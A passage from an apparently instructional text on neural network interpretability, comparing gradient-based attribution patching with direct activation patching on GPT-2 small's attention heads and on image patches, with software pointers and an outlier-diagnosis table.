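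Recent surveys tend to stress how mechanistic interpretability differs from saliency methods. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, treat saliency maps and Grad-CAM as earlier, surface-level methods that gave way to the study of internal mechanisms. The two kinds of method address different questions, but attribution patching (AtP), like the image methods, multiplies a gradient by a difference from a baseline. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report that language researchers at first accused the newer field of rediscovering existing methods. That complaint is partly true of AtP, because researchers were already using its formula to prune networks.

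### Software

Courses usually teach the image methods with Captum, a PyTorch library. Bau and Sankaran both use it, and Potts uses it in a Stanford notebook on a small classifier with five inputs, two of which carry no information about the label. Students can check whether integrated gradients gives those two inputs low attributions before they try it on data where the correct attributions are unknown. For models that generate text, Bau recommends Inseq, which applies input attribution to sequences of tokens.

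Sawant and Krejčí explain that TransformerLens lets researchers store, change or replace activations while a model such as GPT-2 runs. Students can learn these operations from the IOI exercises of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the exercises are meant to show what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like.

### An exercise that joins the two halves

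The following exercise compares a gradient estimate with the experiment it approximates, for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. It reuses Nanda's pair of IOI prompts. The clean prompt ends with "John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to". The metric is again the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

1. Run the model on both prompts. Check that they have the same number of tokens and that the metric is positive for the clean prompt and negative for the corrupted one.
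2. Store every head's output at every token in both runs.
3. Backpropagate from the metric in the corrupted run and store the gradient at every head's output.
4. For each head, multiply the clean output minus the corrupted output by the gradient, and add up the products over all tokens. This is the AtP score.
5. Run the corrupted prompt 144 more times. Each time, replace one head's output at all tokens with its clean value and record the change in the metric.
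6. Plot the AtP scores against the measured changes and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal.

The TransformerLens notebook on IOI is a convenient starting point, but it turns off automatic differentiation at the start, so step 3 won't work until the student turns it back on.

The metric may not be symmetrical around zero. Nanda found that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias toward "John" of about 1 logit, which could turn values of 3 and −3 into 2 and −4. The bias cancels out when measuring changes in the metric, so it doesn't affect the plot. One pair of prompts can still give unrepresentative results, so it helps to swap the clean and corrupted prompts, add other names and average the results.

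Before explaining any outliers, the student should rule out a bug. One check is to move a head's output only a tenth of the way to its clean value and multiply the measured change by ten. If the code is right, the result should usually be much closer to the AtP score than the full patch's effect is. In the earlier example of M(a) = a², the gradient estimate was −2 and the actual change was −1. Moving a only from 1 to 0.9 changes M by −0.19, which gives −1.9 when multiplied by ten.

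Most heads should lie near the diagonal, since AtP is accurate for head outputs in this model. The exceptions are the interesting part:

| Outlier | Possible cause | How to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| AtP near zero, measured change large | A later head's attention is saturated | Fix the later attention weights at their corrupted values and repeat both calculations |
| AtP near zero, measured change larger | Direct and indirect effects nearly cancel in the gradient | Block the gradient through one later layer at a time |
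| AtP large, measured change near zero | Backup heads compensate over the full change | Measure the metric at ten points between the corrupted and clean outputs |

The first two kinds are the false negatives that Kramár and colleagues set out to correct. If holding the attention weights fixed brings a head back to the diagonal, changes in later attention probably caused the error. If Nanda is right about backup heads, a curve of the metric for the third kind would start steeply and end close to its starting value.

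The same plot works for an image classifier. A student can divide a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 squares, cover one square at a time with grey, and record how far the class score falls. The estimate for each square is the sum of gradient × (input − grey) over its pixels, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all 49 squares. Comparing the two plots shows whether the linear estimate is more accurate for attention heads or for squares of a photograph.
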